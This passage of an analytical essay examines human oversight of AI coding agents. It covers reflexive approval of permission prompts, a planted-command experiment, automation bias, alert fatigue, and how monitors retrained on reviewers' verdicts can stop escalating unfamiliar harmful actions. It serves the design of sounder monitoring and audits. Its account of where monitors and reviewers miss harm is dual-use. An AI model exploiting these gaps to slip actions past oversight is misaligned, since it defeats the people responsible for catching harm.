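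Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The figures do show that users are willing to refuse things. But the two rates would differ even if users read every prompt and plan, because most permission prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval, while a user can reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach.

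The 97% also leaves out actions that users have arranged not to see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some or all shell commands run without a prompt, and 62% of users had either switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. One "don't ask again" click can authorise many later actions that nobody reviews. If the software logs each of those actions as approved, the log will contain far more approvals than users actually decided on.

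### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

To measure the miss rate, researchers need requests they already know are harmful. For the study that accompanied those figures, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the test software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

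The testers caught the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The classifier caught nearly everything that the testers caught. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. The classifier missed 116 commands, so testers caught about 5% of its misses, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Having both check every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0%, with the classifier alone, to 89.6%. A company would have learned very little from these testers' verdicts about what its current monitor misses.

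Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each session contained only one such command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to swap in the command. If it did not choose at random, part of the decline could be due to differences in the testers who reached 50 prompts, who may have worked faster and clicked more readily.

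Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in making human review look bad. The testers weren't risking their own code, which may have made them less careful than a developer working on a live project. But they knew they were being evaluated and the planted command was blatant, which should have made the task easier than real review. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe prompts the testers denied. The 13.6% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to another company's reviewers. Still, if developers guarding their own projects caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would approve most of them.

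This table compares how strongly an approval indicates safety in each experiment. A lower ratio means stronger evidence. "Unsafe" means outside the assigned task in Yan's study and against the user's stated restrictions in Hossain and colleagues' study.

| Reviewers | Unsafe requests approved (*m*) | Safe requests approved (*s*) | Ratio *m*/*s* |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Running example (invented) | 50% | 99% | 0.51 |
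| Yan, asked about every action | 40% | 94% | 0.43 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 55% | 92% | 0.60 |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 0.37 |
| Anthropic's testers | 86% | Not reported | At least 0.86 |

If the reviewers in the running example were like Anthropic's testers, they would approve 104 harmful actions instead of 60. The approval rate would rise only from 96% to 98%, which would alarm few people watching a dashboard. But more than 5% of approved actions would be harmful, only slightly below the 6% rate for unreviewed actions.

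If Claude Code's users caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6% and never denied a safe one, 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous to account for the 3% that users deny. Nobody suggests that the figure is near that high. Either real users are much better than the testers, or most of their denials concern commands that would have done no harm. The survey by Wu and colleagues makes the second explanation plausible. Developers said they intervene because the agent misunderstood the task (65%), chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. Users may therefore deny a command because it is wrong or not what they wanted at least as often as because it is dangerous. A monitor trained to treat every denial as a sign of harm will learn some of these preferences as well as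 what users consider dangerous.

### Automation bias and complacency

Several mechanisms could lead to approvals like the testers'. Psychologists studied most of them long before AI agents existed, often with pilots in mind.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simplified simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students had been told that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

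The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these omission errors. On another six occasions the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, and students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times (commission errors). Students estimated the aid's accuracy at about 82% when it was 94%, so blind faith in it does not explain either result.

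In the NASA report on research by Skitka and colleagues, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid improved performance on the events it handled well by more than it harmed performance on the rest. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the research as cause for alarm about modern cockpits, but these results are more mixed. Similarly, a monitor may prevent more harm than it causes overall and still leave its users missing nearly all the problems in the actions it does not escalate.

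In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on attention. Complacency is most likely when another task competes with monitoring. A developer who has to answer permission prompts while working is in much the same position as a student who has to monitor an automated system while operating a joystick.

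Experience offers some protection, though how much is unclear. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

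| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the experiment used no real AI system, so it measured how radiologists respond to supposed machine advice rather than how they work with a deployed product. A smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a stronger effect of experience. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both with and without AI. Each group made only 30 such readings, so these figures are rough.

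Yan's participants were not noticeably stricter when a model escalated actions to them, although escalation ought to push reviewers towards denial. It is closer to a warning than to the recommendations that radiologists received in these studies. In one group, a model allowed eight of the day's actions by itself and escalated the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. People in this group approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. They may not have taken escalation as a sign of danger, or they may have assumed that a monitor would have blocked anything truly dangerous. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

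Automation bias can also persist when reviewers make a serious attempt to check. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a language model was right most of the time but not always, then tested simple ways of helping them judge its answers. None gave an overall advantage, though showing arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong. In a second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the incorrect ones, after researching them online. A likely reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If a reviewer starts by assuming that the agent is competent, half an hour of checking may only strengthen that assumption.

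Something similar happened when people checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A reviewer's stated confidence is therefore a weak basis for deciding which approvals to trust.

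*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) supports that conclusion. In its experiment, 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The programmers had been told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

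Advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with agentic tools made no detectable difference. Programmers also spent longer on the tasks in which they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, but slow verdicts are not necessarily careful ones, because someone who finds a defect also has to spend time fixing it.

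### Attention over a session

Vigilance decline is a separate mechanism, in which a reviewer's performance worsens the longer they keep watching. A reviewer might start a shift alert and sceptical and end it clicking through everything. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is the most direct evidence for agents so far, though, as already mentioned, the early and late testers may not have been alike.

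Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of a much quicker decline. Some tasks in their study contained an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, which should have put the programmers on guard. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, a single uneventful task undid most of the benefit of the warning.

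Over the longer run, however, the programmers in the same study improved, catching 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first solutions had done. The improvement makes it unlikely that attention simply declines with time. Permission prompts may wear people down partly because developers get no feedback when they approve a harmless command and often get none when they approve a harmful one.

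The decline may also come from learning. After 50 harmless prompts, a person has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. We can't tell from Anthropic's figures whether testers were tired or had correctly concluded that the prompts were nearly always safe. In both cases, approvals late in a long session are worth less, and a developer who ignores their position in the session will give them too much weight.

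### Harm that rarely appears

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when they aren't tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% of the same kinds of tools when only 1% of the images did.

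Harmful actions were common in most of the experiments on agents. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day. In the running example, harmful actions make up 6% of the queue, and the share is probably far lower in a product that requests approval for nearly everything. Because harm is rarer there, reviewers would probably do worse than the experiments suggest. Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command in a whole session, had by far the lowest catch rate of the three groups, but the studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

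A monitor can change how reviewers behave by changing what it sends them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises this possibility for AI that sorts mammograms by risk. Radiologists who receive a list with more cancers than usual may unconsciously change their threshold for flagging an image. Similarly, the same reviewers might give better verdicts if a monitor became more precise, because more of its escalations would deserve denial. A developer comparing approvals from before and after the change would then be comparing two kinds of label, even if the reviewers and instructions had stayed the same.

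### Too many alerts

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many of little value. It is well known in hospitals, where software warns doctors about the drugs they prescribe. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that doctors overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. The researchers judged about 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate, with the share ranging from 12% for warnings about doses in patients with kidney problems to 92% for allergy warnings.

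Doctors overrode these two types of alert almost equally often, 78% of the time for kidney warnings and 77% for allergies. They were nearly always wrong to dismiss the kidney warnings but nearly always right to dismiss the allergy alerts, where the fault lay with the alerts themselves. A hospital that looked only at the override rates would have concluded that its doctors were equally careless with both. Similarly, reviewers can approve two types of action 97% of the time, one because the monitor escalates it needlessly and the other because nobody recognises the danger, and the approval rates in the oversight log would not show the difference.

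Approving quickly can also be a sensible use of attention. Several of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that they deliberately check less when little is at stake or when the agent has done well. The figures from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much extra time closer reading takes. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 38.6 seconds with the full log of earlier steps, and the full log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. If 6% of requests are harmful, reviewers spend about 28 extra minutes for each additional harmful request they catch, which most companies would gladly accept. If one request in a thousand is harmful, they spend about 28 extra hours. A developer whose agent works in a sandbox on backed-up files might then reasonably choose the quicker review.

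Anthropic's figure of 97% is therefore consistent with users having correctly judged that most prompts aren't worth their time to read, so it doesn't prove that they behave badly. But when a reviewer approves a request without reading it, the label is equally uninformative whether they had a good reason to skip it or were negligent.

Escalating more actions can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitor that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500. By the three-hundredth routine request, the reviewer is primed to approve and may let through a malicious action they would have caught among five. In the paper's model, the safest escalation rate is lower than escalating everything. This result comes from a simulation rather than observations of real reviewers, and the best rate depends on how fast the reviewer is assumed to tire. A log with more verdicts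 may therefore contain less information than one with fewer.

Some reviewers add information that the automated system lacks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The remaining 10% outperformed it, apparently by making good use of information it did not have, such as a defendant's mental health or financial resources.

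The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar in the records, so these patterns would not have identified them. Angelova and colleagues could tell them apart only because courts record what released defendants go on to do and cases reach judges more or less at random. A company that wants to know which reviewers' approvals to trust usually has neither advantage, and will have to test the reviewers on actions whose harm it already knows.

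## Tracing the errors into the next monitor

A model trained on an oversight log learns to predict verdicts. It becomes a monitor when a developer treats a high predicted chance of denial as a sign of harm. Wrong approvals in the log make the predicted chance of denial too low, and missing verdicts can leave that error permanently uncorrected.

### Wrong approvals as label noise

Statisticians call wrong labels noise. Suppose reviewers approve a share *m* of the harmful actions they see and deny a share *f* of the harmless ones. (Here *f* describes the reviewers, not the monitor's own false positives.) A reviewer can deny an action with features *x* for two reasons. Either it is harmful and they catch it, which has probability (1 − *m*) P(harm | *x*), or it is harmless and they deny it by mistake, which has probability *f* (1 − P(harm | *x*)). Adding the two gives

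P(denied | *x*) = (1 − *m* − *f*) P(harm | *x*) + *f*

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same relation for any two-label problem in which *m* and *f* are the same for every action. The table shows what a model would learn from two groups of reviewers that each deny 1% of harmless actions. The first group misses half of the harmful actions, as in the running example, and the second misses 86.4%, like Anthropic's testers.

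| True risk of harm | Chance of denial, *m* = 50% | Chance of denial, *m* = 86.4% |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 15% | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 13.6% |

Both columns rise with the true risk, as they do whenever *m* + *f* is below 1, so a model trained on either set of verdicts would still rank the actions correctly. But the predicted chance of denial no longer measures the risk of harm, since it always lies between *f* and 1 − *m*, so a threshold on it can't be read as a level of risk.

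Suppose a company wants people to review every action with at least a 2% risk of harm. With the first group of reviewers, it can leave the monitor's threshold at 2%, because missed harms and mistaken denials happen to cancel out at that level. With the second group, a 2% chance of denial corresponds to a 7.9% risk of harm, so the same threshold would let actions with a risk of harm between 2% and 7.9% through without review.

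Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a general version of this. If labels flip at random, at a fixed rate for each class, the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the true labels only in its threshold. This is a problem for a developer who trains a model on verdicts and takes the likelier one, because the model then denies an action only if the true risk exceeds (½ − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*). When reviewers miss half of all harm, that threshold is 100%, so the model won't deny even an action that is certain to do harm. Harmful actions are rare and reviewers miss many of them, so "approve" is nearly always the likelier verdict.

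### When reviewers miss some kinds of harm more than others

Random mistakes of this sort do less damage than mistakes that are more common in some kinds of cases than in others. In the running example, reviewers miss 40% of familiar harm and 80% of unfamiliar harm, and real reviewers' miss rates probably vary in similar ways. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the formula still holds if *m* and *f* vary from case to case, but it no longer guarantees the right order.

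Suppose that 5% of one kind of action is harmful and reviewers catch 80% of the harm, while 10% of another kind is harmful and reviewers catch only 20%. They also deny 1% of the harmless actions of each kind. Reviewers then deny about 5% of the first kind and 2.9% of the second. The second kind is twice as likely to be harmful, but a monitor trained on these verdicts ranks it as safer. The order flips roughly when reviewers' catch rates differ by a larger factor than the risks do. More verdicts from the same reviewers would only make the model more confident in the wrong order, and no single threshold could correct it.

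Menon and colleagues prove that uneven noise preserves the ranking if mistakes depend only on how risky a case really is, mistakes are most common for borderline cases, and the two error rates meet a technical condition. They tested this sort of noise on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping 30% of the training labels, mostly for digits that were hard to tell apart. Two simple methods still classified 94% and 96% of the test images correctly.

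Borderline noise reasonably describes the errors of a conscientious reviewer who struggles with hard cases, but it fits rubber-stamping poorly. Whether a rubber-stamping reviewer misses the harm in a command like `python3 setup.py` depends on how the request looks, not on how dangerous the script is.

There is a second reason not to find this literature very reassuring. Menon and colleagues consider noise that varies by case but is equally likely to flip either label, and find that only a threshold of one half still divides cases as it would with clean labels. Monitors need far lower thresholds because harm is rare.

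Giving a model more information can make it worse at predicting the true outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) studies models that predict arrests as a stand-in for crime. In its simulation, police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same behaviour leads to more arrests there. A model given the neighbourhood always predicted arrests better than one without it, but it predicted crime worse when neighbourhood was only weakly related to behaviour. If two people have equal arrest records, the one from the heavily patrolled area has probably committed fewer offences, but the model given the neighbourhood scores that person as the higher risk.

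Their rule is to leave out a feature if, given the other features, it correlates with the recorded label in one direction and with the truth in the opposite direction. In an oversight log, whether a command runs a script might be such a feature, if scripts do more harm than other commands but reviewers deny them less often. A monitor with that feature would match held-out verdicts better but detect less harm, so a developer who tested it on verdicts would keep the feature. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that purely independent noise does not cause this problem, which comes from mistakes that follow a pattern.

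### How a model can outperform the people it imitates

There is still a good argument for training on verdicts. A model fitted to many decisions learns the average decision for each kind of case, which can be better than the individual decisions that went into it.

The bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues has the best evidence. Besides the model that predicted missed court dates, the researchers trained one to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant, without data on what defendants did after release. They then repeated their comparison of lenient and stricter judges, but chose the additional people to jail using the second model's estimate of how likely judges were to jail them.

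This "predicted judge" matched the stricter judges' 9.9% cut in missed court dates by jailing an extra 4.7% of defendants, compared with the judges' 6.6%. When it also jailed an extra 6.6%, it cut missed court dates by 13.4%, compared with 20.1% for the ranking by predicted risk. On this measure, imitation alone captured about a third of the ranking's improvement over the stricter judges. Kleinberg and colleagues put the share at roughly half, based on the results for all the judges.

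Real judges know more than the model because they see the defendant in person. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that this extra information mostly misled them. A judge's mood or a defendant's appearance might change the decision in one case and not in the next, and these influences cancel out when a model averages over thousands of cases.

To test whether the predicted judge did well merely because it pooled many judges' decisions, the researchers trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. Each of these models also outperformed the judges' actual decisions. The pooled model also outperformed real judges in national data on 151,461 felony defendants.

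Reviewers' verdicts could benefit in the same way, because random inattention matters much less once there are enough verdicts. Suppose a certain command is always harmful, but busy reviewers each notice this only one time in five. The log would show a denial rate of 20% for that command, against 1% for harmless ones. A monitor that blocked everything with a predicted chance of denial above 10% would stop the command every time, although the reviewers whose verdicts trained it had stopped it only a fifth of the time.

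Now suppose that none of the reviewers knows the command is dangerous. They deny it 1% of the time, the same rate as for harmless commands, and collecting a million verdicts wouldn't change that rate. Averaging removes reviewers' independent mistakes but not the ones they share. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the judges also shared a mistake, giving too little weight to a defendant's prior record. A model of their decisions reproduces that mistake, which helps explain why it did much worse than the model trained on outcomes.

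The comparison also makes oversight logs look better than they are. Judges decide every case, whereas reviewers decide only the cases that a monitor escalates. Averaging the reviewers' decisions cannot help with the cases that it doesn't escalate.

### One round of retraining

The running example shows how the two faults combine. Of the 2,000 escalated actions, 600 look familiar and 1,400 look unfamiliar. For simplicity, the next monitor can tell only these two kinds apart. Reviewers deny 1% of the harmless actions of each kind.

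| Escalated actions | Number | Harmful | True harm rate | Harmful and denied | Harmless and denied | Logged denial rate |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Look familiar | 600 | 90 | 15% | 54 | 5 | 9.8% |
| Look unfamiliar | 1,400 | 30 | 2.1% | 6 | 14 | 1.4% |

The developers train a new monitor on the 2,000 verdicts. They set it to escalate an action if the predicted chance of denial is at least 2%, and to keep allowing the kinds of action the old monitor allowed. Familiar-looking actions score 9.8%, so people still review them, but unfamiliar-looking ones score 1.4% and now run without review. The results below assume that the next 100,000 actions are like the last and that the reviewers behave as before.

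| | First monitor | Retrained monitor |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Actions escalated | 2,000 | 600 |
| Share of escalations denied | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| Harmless actions escalated | 1,880 | 510 |
| Harmful actions escalated | 120 | 90 |
| Harmful actions denied | 60 | 54 |
| Harmful actions that ran | 140 | 146 |

The company can see only the first two rows, and both look like progress. Reviewers have 70% less work, and the share of actions they deny has more than doubled, which suggests that the monitor is raising fewer false alarms. If someone tested the reviewers on the harmful actions in their queue, the miss rate would have fallen from 50% to 40%, even though no reviewer had become more careful. But the monitor's recall has dropped from 60% to 45% overall, and from 30% to zero for unfamiliar harm.

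Rubber-stamping pushed the unfamiliar kind's denial rate below the 2% threshold. With correct verdicts the rate would have been 2.1%, and the new monitor would have kept escalating that kind. Reaching the threshold required 28 denials out of 1,400, but reviewers made only 20, of which 14 were mistakes. It also mattered that the misses were uneven across kinds. If reviewers had missed half of the harms in each kind, with the same 60 misses in total, they would have caught 15 of the 30 unfamiliar harms. Together with the 14 mistaken denials, that would have made 29, just enough to keep the kind under review.

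Selective labels then make the error permanent. Suppose the company trains its reviewers and they learn to catch 60% of unfamiliar harm. If actions of the unfamiliar kind still reached them, they would deny 32 of the next 1,400, or 2.3%, and the following monitor would escalate that kind again. But these actions no longer reach the reviewers, so the log doesn't record their improvement. Developers who retrain on all past verdicts will keep getting the old denial rate of 1.4%. If they use only recent verdicts, the model will have no examples of the unfamiliar kind, so its scores for those actions will be guesses.

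The retrained monitor may not be worse overall. It eliminated 1,400 reviews that had stopped only six harmful actions, or one for every 233 reviews. Reviewers might also pay closer attention to a shorter queue with a higher proportion of harmful actions. If they caught 60 of the 90 familiar harms instead of 54, the total caught would return to its earlier level. A company could reasonably choose that trade, but this one can't know it is making it, because its log contains only six correct denials of the unfamiliar kind, mixed in with 14 wrong ones, and no evidence that better reviewers could have caught up to 30.

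The damage also depends on how the company sets the threshold. If it always sent the 2,000 highest-scoring actions to reviewers, the unfamiliar ones would drop out of the queue only if other actions outranked them. A fixed threshold is riskier because rubber-stamping lowers the scores, so a monitor retrained on careless approvals sends fewer actions to review even if the agents have become no safer.

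Retraining more often doesn't help. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* recommends continually updating a small gatekeeping model on the results of what it lets a larger model do, but only where the small model predicts reliably. The paper warns that elsewhere this method does not replace exploration.

### Feedback in predictive policing

Police departments encountered a similar feedback loop earlier. Software such as PredPol, which the Los Angeles police used, uses records of past incidents to predict where crime will occur. Officers go to those places and record the crimes they find, and the software then uses the new records to make further predictions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the effects of this loop.

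They model a city with two areas and one officer as an urn of red and black balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for one area and black for the other. Every day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

If both areas have the same amount of crime, the urn doesn't reliably settle on an equal split. Its long-run proportions are random, with a distribution that depends only on the balls it started with. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the officer ends up going only to the second. Visits were meant to be proportional to crime, so the second area should have received about 52% of them.

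Ensign and colleagues then simulated drug crime in Oakland, using survey-based estimates of where people use drugs. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls in the urn. If police visits had been proportional to estimated drug use, the first area would have received 56.7% of them, but the model sent them all there. The researchers also ran PredPol itself 300 times, each for a simulated year. Its allocation varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the correct share.

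These simulations make one assumption that a monitor's developers can avoid. The urn model counts crimes found without adjusting for how often the officer looked. Developers can instead train a monitor on the share of escalations that reviewers deny, which adjusts for the number of looks. A small difference in risk is then not amplified as long as both kinds of action keep reaching reviewers. In the running example, the feedback loop closed only when one kind fell below the threshold.

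A developer who labels every unescalated action as safe loses this protection. Suppose two kinds of action are equally harmful, but the old monitor escalated the first ten times as often. Reviewers will then have denied about ten times as many actions of the first kind, and the second kind will look ten times safer in the training data. The next monitor will escalate the second kind even less often, through the same feedback as in the urn, with denials in place of arrests.

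### Models that hide alerts doctors would override

Hospitals have come closest to building the loop deliberately. Doctors override most drug warnings, and several research groups have trained models on their responses to hide the warnings that doctors would ignore.

In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) studied 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered a warning at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. Their models used the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the doctor's identity to predict whether the doctor would accept or reject the warning. The best model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.94. They propose that the software show no warning, or only an unobtrusive one, when the model predicts a rejection.

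They did not check whether the doctors had been right to reject the warnings. Because the model is given the prescriber's identity, it would hide most warnings, including correct ones, from a doctor who dismisses nearly all of them. The plan's one safeguard is a weekly email listing all the warnings, including the hidden ones. A doctor might spot a dangerous prescription there, though possibly days after the patient started taking the drug. Unless the hospital also records what doctors do about the email, the hidden warnings would provide no new labels for the next model.

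A much larger study, by Liu and colleagues, covered 3.48 million alerts at an American university hospital. According to a review by Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, the study's best model could have hidden 54% of them. Liu and colleagues required their models to keep at least 99% of the alerts that had succeeded with users. A similar rule for past denials would have blocked the retrained monitor in the running example, which drops 20 of the 79. But the rule doesn't protect a kind of alert that users always dismiss, however often it is right.

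*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports a detailed review of medical records at a hospital with a drug-warning system. Only 7.3% of the alerts were clinically appropriate, and doctors responded wrongly to 6% of all alerts. Appropriate alerts were almost twice as common as inappropriate ones among those wrong responses, so doctors got more than half of the appropriate alerts wrong but only about 2% of the inappropriate ones. These figures are rough because the reviewers could not judge every response, but they are close to the 50% miss rate and 1% wrong-denial rate in the running example. A model trained on these responses would be right about the great majority of alerts but would learn very little from the few appropriate ones.

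*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* raises the same objection, that models relying on users' responses may perpetuate poor clinical decisions. It instead uses evidence from the patient's history. If a patient has already taken a drug without a reaction, an allergy warning for that drug is probably false, regardless of how doctors responded to earlier warnings.

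Vanderbilt University Medical Center used responses more cautiously. Its *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a model that looked for patterns in which alerts users accepted and turned them into 1,727 suggestions. One was based on the pattern that users rarely accept breast cancer screening alerts for hospice patients. Of the 1,727, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and clinicians in interviews confirmed another 20 as good practice. Together, these 96 would have removed 9.3% of nearly three million alerts.

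That is a far smaller cut than 54%, but a clinician can assess the reason for each of the 96 rules. For example, a person can see that screening a dying patient for cancer is pointless without knowing how often doctors dismissed the alert. A developer could use an oversight log in the same way. If reviewers nearly always approved a kind of command, someone would investigate it, and the developer would change the monitor only if that person found the command safe.

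None of this evidence shows the loop operating in a real hospital. Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies of AI for improving drug alerts, but only two of the systems were in use, and both predicted prescribing errors. The models that predicted users' responses had been run only on past data, so nobody has measured what happens when such a model learns from the alerts it has left visible.

### Incident reports and independent detectors

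The loop weakens if some labels reach the log without passing through the monitor. Incident reports are the obvious source of such labels, and the policing model gives a rough idea of how many a company would need. Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, so Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the urn with an adjustable weight. For the two areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%, their formula gives the following long-run results.

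| Weight on residents' reports | Share of visits to the area with more crime |
| ---: | ---: |
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% (correct share) | 52% |

Even a few reports prevent the worst outcome, but the allocation is nearly right only when reports make up much of the data. In the Oakland simulation, equal weights reduced the error without removing it. The formula also assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is. Reports about agents won't meet that assumption, because they mostly cover conspicuous harm.

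In the running example, complaints would have to come early. The unfamiliar kind of action is eight denials short of the threshold for escalation. If eight of the 24 harmful actions that reviewers approved led to complaints, and someone traced each complaint to its log entry and corrected the label, the next monitor would keep escalating that kind. Suppose instead that the developers wait for another round, in which 1,400 similar actions run without review, and add these to the training data as safe unless someone complains. They would then need 36 complaints about 54 harmful actions, and each further round without complaints would make the kind look safer.

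It makes more sense to give a serious report more influence than one training example among thousands. A developer who learns that an unfamiliar command has leaked a password can write a rule that escalates all such commands, whatever the model predicts. Reviewers will then see these commands again and know what to look for.

A second source of labels is a detector that does not depend on the reviewers' verdicts. The hospital software MedAware looks for probable prescribing errors rather than predicting whether a doctor will accept a warning. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware generated 10,668 alerts at two medical centres in Boston, and that the existing system would have missed 68.2% of them. A hospital could never find such missed cases by studying responses to its old alerts. Experts checked a random sample of MedAware's alerts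 against patients' records and found that 79.7% were clinically valid.

Such a detector works better as an addition than as a replacement. Graafsma and colleagues report that at an Israeli hospital, MedAware raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions and the older system on 37.1%. Doctors changed something after 43% of MedAware's alerts and 5.3% of the older system's. *Partnerships to advance patient safety* describes this as over eight times as many prescribing changes, but that is true only per alert. Per thousand prescriptions, the older system led to about 20 changes and MedAware to fewer than two. Many of those 20 may have been trivial, and sparing doctors hundreds of interruptions is valuable in itself. But a hospital that judged the two systems by the share of alerts doctors act on would be using the same misleading measure as the company with the retrained monitor.

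For coding agents, a detector could check an action's effects after it runs, such as whether files outside the task changed or a password appeared in a log. Another model can also serve as the detector if its developers did not train it on the same verdicts. Anthropic's classifier, for example, caught most of the dangerous commands that human testers approved. Every detector misses some kinds of harm, though, and any that the monitor also misses will go undetected.

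Ensign and colleagues also found a way to correct the police records. If officers spend 90% of their days in one area, the department discards the records of 90% of the crimes they find there, and only 10% of those they find in the other. This cancels the effect of looking more often in one place, and in the simulations both the urn and PredPol then stayed close to the correct shares. The method works because the daily draw always leaves some chance of a visit to either area. But the retrained monitor never escalates the unfamiliar kind of action, so there are no verdicts to adjust. To get any, the company has to send reviewers some actions the monitor would have allowed, which is the purpose of a random audit.

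## Reviewing a random sample of unescalated actions

In a random audit, reviewers check a random sample of the actions the monitor didn't escalate. If the retrained monitor in the running example had kept sending reviewers a random tenth of the 1,400 unfamiliar-looking actions, the company would have had about 140 new verdicts on such actions each round. An audit also lets the company estimate how much harm its monitor misses, which it can't do from verdicts on escalated actions.

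### The procedure

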